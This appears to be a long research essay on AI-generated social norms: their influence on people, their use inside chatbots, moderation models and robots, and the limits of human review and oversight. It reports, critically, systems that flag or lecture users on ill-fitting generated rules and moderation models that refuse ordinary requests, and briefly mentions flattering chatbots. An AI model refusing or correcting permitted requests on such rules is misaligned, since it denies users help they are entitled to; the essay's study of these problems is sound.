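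A common objection to such experiments is that participants may guess what the researchers want and oblige them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested for this directly, in one case with 752 people and a moral dilemma, and found no evidence of it. The gap between what people think of a machine and how far they follow it also matters for labelling. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw chatbots that flatter their users, but not how much those chatbots influenced them.

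### Experiments closer to norm statements

Norm statements could influence readers less than this advice does, because advice recommends an option for the reader's own problem, whereas a general rule leaves her to decide whether it applies. They could instead influence readers more, because "it is rude" looks like a fact, while a recommendation obviously comes from somebody.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, come closest to testing the wording of norms. They showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, four versions of a chatbot that gave identical health information. One described what other health workers usually do, another told stories about them, a third used the formal voice of the health department, and the fourth was neutral. The workers liked the stories best and often trusted that version even when its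 advice was wrong. They liked the official voice least, but it prompted them to stop and check. Both effects grew stronger when the right course of action was less clear.

This is surprising if one expects the danger to come from official-sounding sentences. These workers deal with the health department all the time and may have learned to compare its instructions with conditions in the villages. People who rarely deal with officials might react differently. The study also tested medical guidance presented as a norm, not statements about manners or morals. Still, it suggests that people can scrutinize a friendly "people like you do this" less than an order.

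*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song et al., 2025) tested whether a norm can influence people when no human group holds it. Each of the 29 participants joined an online discussion with five AI agents that favoured giving to a children's charity. The agents resembled 13 of the participants in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, but not the other 16. Participants could donate up to $5 of their payment. Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 in the first group and from $0.16 to $0.38 in the second, where the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

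People in the first group also reported stronger norms in favour of giving and more peer pressure. One participant wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same," although the others were all programs. But the agents also argued for the charity, and every participant met a group of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the apparent norm from that of the arguments. With so few people, a handful of generous donors could have produced much of the difference.

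Even a single AI bystander may exert some pressure. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people talked to a persuasive chatbot alongside another AI agent. If that agent was persuaded, participants found the chatbot's case more persuasive and changed their attitudes more than if it resisted. When it resisted, they changed their attitudes to eating habits less than people who talked to the chatbot without a second agent.

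A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people true and false norms in each of the four wordings in the table, then ask how many others they think hold the norm, whether they agree with it, what they would do, and whose view they think it is. The last question is the most relevant to whether readers take a norm as authoritative, and the experiments on advice did not include it.

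### How a false norm can change behaviour

A norm statement can influence people without convincing them that the norm is right, because people also act on what they believe others do. In a 1990 paper on littering, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people were more likely to drop a leaflet where there was already litter on the ground, which showed them that others had littered there.

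The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. People can therefore prefer to follow a norm even when these beliefs are false.

Suppose a company has a model write a guide for new staff, and the guide says it is rude to leave the office before your manager does, though nobody there cares. A new employee reads the guide and stays until seven. The next one reads it too, and sees the first staying late. After a few rounds of hiring, the older staff notice that everyone junior stays late and start to wonder about those who don't. The claim was false when the model wrote it, but people made it true by acting on it, without having to think it was a good rule.

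Generated norms can be wrong about what people think. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that older ChatGPT models' ratings differed clearly from those of 940 people in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did.

But one false sentence will usually have little effect. Wadhwa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 89 randomised trials in which messages about norms, sent by text or printed on posters and leaflets, had largely no effect on average. Telling people what most others do can even backfire when few do the desired thing, because people learn that the bad habit is common. If health campaigns with real statistics often change nothing, a single sentence about blenders probably won't either. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could do better because it talks to each person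 individually and can sound like a peer. The donations in Feng and colleagues' study fit that idea, but a study of 29 people can't outweigh 89 trials. People in the office adopted the rule because every newcomer read the same guide and then saw others obeying it, which is a much stronger influence than a single message.

### Who is most exposed

Bicchieri's conditions suggest that people are most at risk when, like newcomers, they have few other ways of finding out what those around them do and expect. Someone who moved into a building yesterday doesn't know whether the neighbours mind a blender, so they can't dismiss a wrong statement about it as a resident of ten years could. The Indian health workers relied more on the stories when the right course was unclear, as it usually is for a newcomer. Ikeda found that people with a stronger fear of being wrong were more influenced by advice from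 both ChatGPT and experts, and that this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. Many newcomers presumably have that fear, although neither study was about them.

Many people new to adult life already ask AI for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice. Nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada, however, had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. The 68% also includes every kind of advice, and people don't always take the advice they ask for.

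The Korean article *I like you better than people* (Kim, 2026) describes a recruitment company's survey of 1,110 young job seekers in South Korea. Seventy per cent had confided a worry to an AI, and 76% of those had acted on its advice at some point. Asked whom they turn to first with a problem, 31% said a friend, 26% an AI and 18% their family. The AI has only the young person's account, while a friend or parent will often know the people involved and what they expect.

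Using chatbots may also make asking them for advice seem more normal. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants were slightly more accepting of people seeking advice from chatbots after the study than before it. Their acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI rose about four times as much. Participants whose chatbot was personalised were less accepting of advice-seeking afterwards than the control group, so the change doesn't seem to depend on personalisation.

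When a model misdescribes a group's norms, members of that group are better protected than newcomers because they often know that the statement is wrong. The exceptions are members who learned little of the group's customs at home, such as the grandchildren of immigrants. They may want to do what "people like us" do, and the donation experiment suggests that norms influence people more when they seem to come from people like themselves.

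However, people who know that a stated norm is wrong can still be harmed by others who believe it. Suppose a supervisor reads that employees from a certain country consider it rude to disagree with a superior, and so stops asking one of them for her opinion in meetings. She would happily disagree with him, but she may never see the claim, and her silence will look to him like evidence that it was right.

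## What happens when designers build generated norms into other systems

The supervisor in that example had read the claim about his employee and could have asked her whether it was true. When designers build a generated norm into a chatbot or robot, the software acts on it, often without anyone reading it. The person affected may see only a refusal or a polite correction.

### Why designers reach for a ready-made norm

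Anyone who releases a chatbot has to decide how it should respond when a user says something alarming. In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) gave three models the remark "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", and all three gave replies that condoned it. One remedy at the time was to change the subject with a canned reply, but this interrupts the conversation and can also cut off harmless talk about race or gender.

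Having people judge every case is slow and expensive. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, trained software to play text adventure games without behaving badly. An average game allows around 10¹⁴ commands at each step, and they call it unrealistic to have people rate the moves throughout training. Delphi could rate any move, and chatbot designers could take ready-made rules of thumb from Social-Chem-101.

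Delphi's makers welcomed this kind of reuse. The preprint by Jiang and colleagues that calls Delphi's judgements descriptive also has a chapter on "positive downstream applications", and it cites the game project and ProsocialDialog as follow-up work. Jiang co-wrote both, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund them through its Machine Common Sense programme. The funding is evidence of interest but not of any military use.

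In their game paper, Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe Delphi as a "value prior" that has learned "what's ethically acceptable or not in everyday situations". They say that the knowledge was "publicly polled" and warn that it leans heavily towards Western norms. But a program can't take that warning into account unless someone builds it into the calculation. A reader who learns that most people disapprove of something can still decide to do it, whereas a filter compares a number with a cut-off and blocks the message or lets it through, whether the number represents a moral truth or the guesses of a few crowd workers.

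### From a rule of thumb to a refusal

Social-Chem-101 contains the situation "hoping to spam others" and the rule "It's bad to intentionally disrupt others." Kim and colleagues turned such pairs into a safety system in several steps:

1. GPT-3 rewrites the situation as something a user might say, and continues the conversation as a person who is behaving badly.
2. A crowd worker chooses a rule from a list or writes a new one, then writes a reply that steers the speaker towards it. For situations from a dataset without rules of thumb, a model trained on Social-Chem-101 supplies the list.
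3. Three workers label the speaker's words as casual, needing caution, or needing intervention by a human.
4. The researchers train a model called Canary on the results. Given a conversation *c*, it writes a safety label *s* and a rule *r*, sampling from p(*s*, *r* | *c*).
5. A designer adds Canary's rule to another chatbot's prompt, and that chatbot writes the reply.

Suppose a tenant tells such a chatbot that she plans to message everyone in her building about a rent increase. Canary could label this as needing caution and supply the rule about disrupting others, which a worker wrote with spam in mind. The chatbot might then ask whether she has considered her neighbours' time, but she would not see the label or the rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Canary sometimes generates irrelevant rules and flags casual conversations.

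The best version of Canary, which was first trained on Delphi's training data, gave the right label 77.1% of the time. The same base model scored 73.4% when trained only on Kim and colleagues' labelled conversations. It scored 73.1% when first trained on Social-Chem-101, so learning those rules beforehand did not improve the accuracy of its labels.

When the researchers added the rules to GPT-3's prompt, human judges preferred the results two to three times as often as GPT-3's unaided replies, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. The test used 600 conversations that Canary had already flagged, from a dataset about bad behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often someone like the tenant would get an undeserved lecture. Kim and colleagues leave open what happens when a chatbot applies rules that don't match the user's own values.

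The AI company Together released *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B* (2023) for other developers to use. The model's page lists ProsocialDialog as a dataset, and the model uses that dataset's labels to refuse requests rather than to correct users. According to the model card, v1 checks both the user's question and the chatbot's answer, and can replace the answer with a notice that the request could not be answered. In the card's example, "I want to call in sick" gets the label "casual" with no rule beside it. Canary's output also included rules, which might have explained a refusal.

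The moderation model is the closest of these systems to a shipped product. Together opened its chatbot kit to public testing, and the card lists the kit's main chatbot as one that the moderation model can supervise. Canary and the game-playing agent were research prototypes.

Canary also affected a chatbot that never received its rules. In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) generated 2.2 million conversations with GPT-3.5 to train a chatbot called Cosmo. They used Canary to discard conversations that needed human intervention. These made up 4.3% of the total and were usually about crimes or emergencies. The precaution was sensible, but a user who finds Cosmo clumsy in an emergency could not trace the problem to the missing conversations.

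### When the norm becomes a score

The game-playing agent shows how a judgement can disappear into a model. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained a small language model to suggest commands, using records of earlier games. Delphi rated each command in its context, and the researchers used the rating to weight the training example:

loss = λ (1 − P(bad | *c*, *a*)) × *L*

Here *c* is the situation, *a* is the command, *L* is the ordinary training loss, and λ is a constant. If Delphi gives a 0.9 probability that stealing a lamp is bad, the example counts for a tenth of its normal weight, and the small model learns to suggest such thefts less often. The agent then chooses among the suggestions. It steals less often because the small model seldom suggests theft, not because the agent refuses.

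The method worked fairly well. Harm relative to progress through the games was 0.33, 25% lower than the best earlier agent's 0.44. The agent also earned slightly more of the available points, 3.76% compared with 3.62% for the next best. The measure of harm is uncertain, though, because crowd workers who reviewed a sample of the games' moral labels in context agreed with the labels about whether an action was good or bad only 67% of the time.

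A designer can build part of a caveat into a system's calculations. *MoralDial* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained chatbots to discuss moral questions, using rules from Social-Chem-101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. It discarded corrected answers that depended on rules with low estimated agreement, so the agreement label affected what the chatbots learned.

They then used the same kind of label to give some rules much more power. To score an answer for safety, a program looks among the rules with the highest estimated agreement and severity, and retrieves the *k* rules closest in meaning. A classifier estimates whether the answer agrees with each one, and

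safety = minᵢ [P(agreeᵢ) − P(disagreeᵢ)]

If three rules give 0.8, 0.6 and −0.7, the safety score is −0.7, so one rule is enough to fail an answer, even a rule the program retrieved by mistake. Sun and colleagues say the score reflects "the most accepted social norms", but the agreement labels are crowd workers' guesses. The classifier also correctly identified agreement, disagreement or neutrality in only 78.4% of cases.

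### Norms as instructions to a robot

Stored norms may have much less influence when they are only text in a prompt. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated robot in 550 everyday scenes where it could reach a goal politely or rudely. For example, it could cross a road at the crossing or cut straight across. Three leading models planned the robot's actions. When the prompt did not mention norms, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant norm in only 24.7%.

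The researchers then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of help:

| What the model received | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about norms | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five entries retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A norm that a small model wrote after seeing the scene | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| A human-written description of the scene, with no norm | 67.5% | 67.1% |
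| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

NormBank's entries, which mostly concern behaviour under stated conditions, made almost no difference. This offers limited reassurance that models won't obey whatever norm a designer supplies, because Zhao and colleagues didn't separately check whether the five entries were relevant. The model may have failed to use relevant norms or received irrelevant ones. The description of the scene helped far more, which suggests that the model had already learned most of the norms but hadn't recognised that they applied.

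The norms written for each scene had a larger effect, so they could also mislead the planner more. The small model identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When the researchers hid the picture, so that the model had to guess a norm from the goal alone, the planner's success rate in reaching the goal fell from 74.2% to 31.6%. Cases in which the robot followed the norm but failed its task rose from 4.2% to 20.9%. These results give an idea of how badly incorrect generated norms may misdirect a robot's actions, a risk that Zhao and colleagues warn about.

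### Rules with penalties and appeals

Some designers want generated rules that an organisation can enforce. *Behavior is Not Enough* contrasts explicit rules, which are precise but rigid, with social norms, which cover more situations and leave enforcement to people's reactions. Designers who turn a norm into a rule therefore have to decide what the norm left open, such as who must obey it and what happens to someone who doesn't.

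In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), Kong, Yin and colleagues divide these decisions into five parts: whom the rule covers, what triggers it, what it requires or forbids, what counts as evidence, and the procedure for exceptions, penalties and appeals. They tested their method in simulated settings such as a restaurant, a farm and a public square, and on 53 tasks from real policies. For restaurant shifts, a model with an ordinary prompt wrote a fluent rule that relied on timestamps from a nonexistent attendance system, so an employee accused under the rule would have no record to check.

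Their program starts with a rough rule and changes one or two parts at a time. It scores each version partly on whether the available records support it, and accepts a change from *a* to *a′* with probability

min(1, exp((score(*a′*) − score(*a*)) / 0.08))

The search always accepts a change that raises the score. It also accepts a change that lowers the score by 0.08 about 37% of the time, which helps it move past a mediocre version that no single change would improve. After 200 steps, a language model turns the result into prose.

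The average quality score was 81.0%, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary prompt. In a separate check of 48 tasks, human annotators judged 75.0% of the rules enforceable in practice. But the quality score covers only clarity, enforceability, style and faithfulness to the manager's goal, not whether the rule is fair or whether employees would accept it. Replacing the candidate requirements with material from unrelated goals cut the score by 4.7 points, while doing the same to the candidate procedures made little difference, so a rule could score well with a poor appeals process.

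These rules are openly prescriptive. One version of the editing prompt rules out softening "forbidden" to "discouraged", whereas NORMCRAFT's instructions are to avoid words of judgement. In one respect such rules are more honest than a hidden filter, because an employee can read the rule, see the penalty and find out how to appeal. Kong and colleagues say that nobody should use their materials for automated enforcement without independent review.

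Enforcement can be more drastic among AI agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), designers put norms such as "do not post toxic content" in the agents' prompts, and agents can report one another. A report can lead to an agent's removal, after which the agent earns nothing. The researchers assume a function that determines whether an agent broke a norm, which is reasonable for an experiment on enforcement. Nobody has such a function for "It's bad to intentionally disrupt others", and the tenant and her landlord would probably disagree about whether she had broken that norm.

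### Whether an explicit norm is easier to fix

Designers have a good answer to much of this, because they can both read a written norm and change it. Kim and colleagues kept Canary separate from the chatbot so that they could update it when norms changed, without retraining the whole system. If the tenant complained, an engineer with access to the logs could find the rule about disrupting others and see at once why it didn't fit.

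Finding the rule is easier than removing it. Canary generates its rules anew each time from what it learned in training, so the engineer can't delete an entry and would have to retrain it with corrected examples. A system that retrieves norms from a list, as in the NormBank test, is easier to repair because a deleted entry can't be retrieved again. The game-playing agent is the hardest to correct, since Delphi's verdicts remain only as small changes in another model's weights. The designers' answer therefore holds best for systems that keep the norm as text until they act on it and record which norm they used.

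Written norms also go out of date. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) argues that norms change too quickly, and differ too much between communities, for a model's stored knowledge to keep up. It favours having agents learn a group's norms by observing what the group punishes. In the experiments, a group of agents stopped sharing answers with any newcomer that broke a hidden rule, such as one requiring a particular symbol. Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions largely failed to learn the rules. Those with an extra component for working out norms did better, but they also copied the group's meaningless habits. One concluded that every response needed the required symbol, a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". For now, learning norms this way is a poor substitute for a list that people can read and edit.

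Even a well-kept list doesn't correct the copies that other designers have already made. If Kim and colleagues repaired Canary, the conversations it removed from Cosmo's training data would still be missing, and Together's moderation model would still reflect the old labels until someone retrained it.

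## Can human reviewers catch what is wrong before release?

The makers of a norm can't withdraw it once other designers have copied it, so the best time to stop a bad one is before release. Most projects that generate norms have had people look at some of the output, but usually to measure how well the method worked, and a measurement of average quality doesn't identify which norms to hold back.

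### What earlier projects checked

Fung and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate each of 100 samples from NormSage. The workers took a minute or two per task and earned $15 an hour. They scored the norms from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including correctness, on which the best version of NormSage averaged 4.6. The researchers did not use the ratings to remove any norms from the database of 20,500.

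GPT-3 determined which norms to remove by checking whether they were correct. Fung and colleagues tested this check by asking crowd workers to label norms as correct or incorrect, keeping only those on which at least three workers agreed. On the resulting 100 norms, half of them correct, GPT-3 was right 81% of the time and a much smaller model 82%. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 tended to accept sentences it had written itself.

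The test left out contested norms, for which a plain "yes" misleads readers most. Even on easy cases, many errors get through at 81%. Suppose that a fifth of the candidates were wrong, and that GPT-3 caught 81% of the wrong ones and passed 81% of the right ones. About 5.5% of the norms that passed would then be wrong, or more than 1,100 of the 20,500.

Fung and colleagues also tested norms that name a culture. They took contradictory pairs, such as a norm that Pakistani couples often don't meet until their wedding day and a norm that British couples normally meet before it. They hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both to match each norm to its culture. The annotators were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a stereotype would also pass this test, because anyone who has heard it knows which culture it is about. The result shows that the norms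 fit what people associate with a culture, which may not be what its members do or approve of.

For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues had three workers judge each generated rule in their test, mainly on how well it applied to a chatbot's answer. They told the workers to assume that the rule was true. Even on that assumption, nearly 28% of the best model's rules were irrelevant. Workers also judged whether each rule was well formed. 89% of one model's rules passed, compared with 83% of human-written ones, so clumsy writing won't help a reviewer spot the machine's mistakes.

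Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, describe their dataset as "human-validated". They wrote 120 scenes in which a request is ambiguous unless the listener knows a norm. In one, a person who is cooking asks a robot for "the spatula" when the kitchen has both clean and dirty ones. Nine or ten people answered each question, and the researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected came first or tied for first among the answers. A program then varied the details of those scenes to produce 9,000 scenes, which nobody independently validated.

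Support for the 51 scenes is uneven. Across all of them, people chose only the expected object in half the responses, and chose it along with others in another third. Agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.113 to 0.215 depending on the norm. The norm against serving with decorative items rests on two scenes and 17 responses, yet it accounts for 1,000 of the 9,000 final scenes. Dropping the other 69 scenes also removed most of the evidence that people didn't share the researchers' expectations.

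Wu and Goldwasser (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, had a model write 1,743 conversations and identify 5,709 norm violations in them. People judged 82% of a random sample valid. If the sample was typical, about 1,000 of the labelled violations are invalid, and checking a sample can't identify the ones outside it.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 norms drawn at random from NormSage's database and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the norms is bad, the chance of drawing a clean sample is roughly

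(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If about 3% of the norms are bad, a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. A reviewer who finds no bad norms in such a sample therefore can't rule out an error rate of 3%, or some 615 bad norms in total. To bring that limit down to about 20, the reviewer would need to find none in a sample of roughly 3,000.

The sample is least informative about culture-specific norms, which seem most likely to cause harm. They make up only 1,250 of the 20,500 norms, so a random sample of 100 would contain about six. Finding no errors in those six would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% among culture-specific norms, or about 490 norms. Anyone who relies on sampling should therefore draw a separate, fairly large sample for each culture.

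The alternative is to review every norm. If three reviewers each spent one minute on each of 20,500 norms, they would need 1,025 hours between them. At Fung and colleagues' rate of pay, that would cost about $15,400, which a funded project could probably afford. For the 155,929 norms that Pham and colleagues generated with ChatGPT, the same review would take nearly 7,800 hours and cost about $117,000.

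It is less clear what reviewers can catch in a minute. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on most of the tables. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could see only by applying the definitions on the screen.

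Those questions had objective answers, and the participants had everything they needed in front of them. A norm that misdescribes a custom resembles the conceptual errors more than the swapped digits, but the reviewer has no table to check it against. Reviewers of norms could therefore do worse than 31%, although those who know the custom well might do much better.

Adding reviewers can even make matters worse if a norm needs a majority against it before anyone removes it. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 31% chance of catching a conceptual error. The chance that at least two of them object is

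3 × 0.31² × 0.69 + 0.31³ ≈ 0.23

which is lower than for one reviewer working alone. If a single objection is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%. (Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so 67% is probably optimistic.) The price is false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the good norms, 27% of the good norms will get at least one objection. One objection should therefore be enough to hold a norm back for a closer look, but not enough to delete it.

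### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

In most review schemes, people read the machine's answer and decide whether to accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects judgements with no single right answer. In their study, 410 crowd workers labelled quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines in New York during the pandemic, with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. A label counted if at least three of five workers chose it.

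Without help, the workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Counting only the labels that all five workers chose, the overlap with GPT-4's rose from 8% to as much as 38%. One version told workers that the suggestions came from an AI, and they still followed them.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Unaided workers found data cited as a reason for a vaccine decision in 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest personal motive on the list. Workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. The assisted workers were more confident but no faster, although they spent some of their extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

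Readers usually take agreement among reviewers as a sign of quality because they assume each reviewer reached the same view separately. If all the reviewers began with the same suggestion, their agreement may show only that the suggestion was plausible. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's score for accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when they graded it against labels it had influenced instead of labels people made without its help.

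The workers may have been right to follow GPT-4 in some cases, since the unaided crowd's labels could also be wrong. But reviewers are supposed to add judgement independent of the model's, and most of that disappeared. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test experts or members of the communities concerned, who might be less likely to follow the model. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

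Jiang and colleagues used this kind of review to produce Delphi+, with at least three annotators for each question. The review helped somewhat, since Delphi+ made fewer errors than Delphi on the human-rights statements. But the annotators had seen Delphi's "it's okay" or "it's wrong" before forming a view, so they probably let through many answers they wouldn't have given themselves.

The reviewers also had to supply a better answer whenever they objected. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to enter the right figure after rejecting a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. For a norm that many people may copy, missing an error seems worse than doing an unnecessary second check, so rejecting a norm should take no more effort than approving it.

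Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a chance of a bonus for the best results, but this made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who were sceptical of AI did catch more errors than people who liked it, so a project could include some sceptics among its reviewers at no extra cost.

Later experiments had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Seeing the answers did no measurable harm, but it helped little on the questions where the AI most needed correcting.

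*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) explains how a careful person can still miss a fault. Its 36 participants supervised AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not run the one test that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people usually found the defect as on tasks where they did not. Someone who rereads a norm and finds it sensible is in a similar position, because rereading provides no evidence about what people in the community think.

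An explanation beside the norm may not help either. NormSage stores GPT-3's reasons with its verdicts, and a fluent reason could make a reviewer more willing to agree. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied people who judged news articles while seeing an AI's label and explanation. Its design can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label or of rereading the article, so whether explanations sway reviewers remains an open question.

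### Faults that reviewers can and can't settle

| Possible fault | Who or what could settle it |
|---|---|
| The norm is garbled, or has nothing to do with its source | Any careful reader who can see the source |
| It gets the law or a medical fact wrong | A reviewer who looks it up |
| It attributes to a group a custom the group doesn't have | Several members of the group, and preferably a survey |
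| It omits an exception | People who live with the rule, though they may not think of every case |
| It harms some of the people it describes | Those people can identify harms; others may have to weigh them against the norm's uses |
| It overstates how many people agree | A survey |
| The database covers some groups thinly or only through stereotypes | Someone who examines the whole collection |
| People follow the norm but ought not to | No reviewer; the dispute is a moral one |

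Projects often ask reviewers how many people share a norm, but the correlation of 0.17 in the Moral Integrity Corpus suggests reviewers are bad at answering this. They did only somewhat better at judging how serious it would be to break a rule, with a correlation of 0.30. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make their average guess steadier, but it could still be wrong about the public.

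Reviewers can't settle moral disputes either. If they vote on whether people should follow a custom, the result is another opinion, and an "approved" mark would make that opinion look like a finding. This is partly why Talat and colleagues think that no level of accuracy makes a machine's moral verdicts safe.

### What the law can expect of an overseer

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make things worse, because a flawed system looks acceptable once someone is nominally in charge, and its makers and users can blame that person when it fails. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate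 and that the proposed oversight works.

*Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green for the finding that oversight often becomes "procedural rather than substantive". Green was writing about governments, but his criticism also fits a norm dataset whose makers call it human-validated because people checked 51 of its 9,000 scenes. Review can still help, as the improvement in Delphi+ shows. Makers should have to report what their reviewers caught. They could measure this by planting false norms and counting how many the reviewers find, as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures.

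Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

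Knowing that a suggestion came from an AI may not be enough to protect reviewers from its errors. The workers who knew this followed the suggestions anyway, although nobody had warned them about automation bias. Requiring a second person's confirmation seems more promising, provided that person doesn't see the first one's answer.

Article 14 would rarely apply to a collection of norms itself. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education and credit, so the article could apply to a system that used generated norms to assess job applicants, but not to a database that researchers publish. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already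 cover. When a system must comply depends on what happened to that proposal.

An overseer also needs the power to change the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that someone who understood a system and could influence it be answerable for what it does. A manager who is formally responsible but can't change the system doesn't meet this condition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites Madeleine Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", her name for cases in which the blame for a failure falls on a person who had little control over it. A crowd worker who clicks "acceptable" 500 times a day and never learns what happened to the norms she rejected could easily be blamed in this way.

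### A procedure for norm statements

These findings suggest a procedure that differs from past practice mainly in the order of its steps and in who can stop a release. No one has tested the full procedure.

1. An editor sorts the norms. Those that name a group, or that concern health, law or safety, get a full review by five people. The rest get a short review by three.
2. The reviewers for a norm about a group are members of that group who differ in age, sex and region. At least one of them is someone whom the norm restricts or puts at a disadvantage.
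3. Each reviewer first sees only the situation, and writes what people there would expect. Reviewers work separately.
4. Each reviewer then sees the norm and its source, and answers four questions. Do people believe this? Which people? When does it fail? Whom could it harm?
5. The record keeps every answer and the reason for it, including the answer from before the reviewer saw the norm.
6. Any reviewer can hold a norm back. A named editor then rejects it, narrows it, or releases it with the disagreement attached, and signs a written reason.

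Five reviewers spending five minutes each on each of the 1,250 culture-specific norms in NormSage's database would need about 520 hours combined. Three reviewers spending a minute each on each of the other 19,250 norms would need about 960. The total is under 1,500 hours, not counting the editor's time, and reviewers with the right background may well cost more than $15 an hour.

**Answering before seeing the norm.** Schroeder and colleagues' findings support this step, since their unaided workers gave labels far more independent of GPT-4's than the assisted workers did, and took no longer. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, use a similar method at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators decide what a sentence reveals about its speaker before anyone considers a model's answer. A senior expert then reviews selected cases where the annotator and the model disagree.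 Gao and colleagues adopted this order to reduce the model's influence, but they didn't compare it with the usual one. The order is also a mild version of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept a machine's advice.

A model can help at this stage without steering anyone, by flagging for the editor each case where a reviewer's first answer differs from the generated norm. Reviewers may change their answers when they see the norm, sometimes for good reasons, such as remembering a custom they had forgotten. Recording the answers from before and after lets the editor see how often reviewers change their minds.

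Members of a group can recognize true norms that outsiders might reject because they have never heard of them, as a NormBank rater did with a custom at Cambodian New Year. Eriksson and colleagues' survey of 90 societies showed that local people also know things that models don't. Their mistakes vary more than models' do, so asking several people separately is better than asking one.

Nobody seems to have tested whether members of a group resist a model's suggestions better than outsiders do. Five members also can't speak for a group of millions, and the more powerful members may deny an unflattering custom or defend a harmful one. Reviewers should therefore say whether they object to a norm because it is false or because publishing it would do harm. If a custom of inviting only men to client dinners exists, a newcomer may need to know about it, so an editor could release the description with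 the objection attached.

**Recorded disagreement.** Gao and colleagues settle on one label for each case, which suits a product that needs a single answer. Jiang and colleagues did better with Delphi+ by keeping annotators' conflicting answers in the training data, although Delphi+ still gives users a single verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) goes further by recording the moral grounds people chose as well as their verdicts. It treats the majority's answer as a point of comparison, not as moral truth. The grounds would be useful to an editor because two reviewers who both call a norm wrong may want opposite changes to it.

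A split among reviewers does not measure how opinion is divided in the group they come from. Even if five reviewers were a random sample of that group, three votes out of five would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% support. The record should give the vote count and describe the reviewers, and nobody should convert the count into a percentage of the population.

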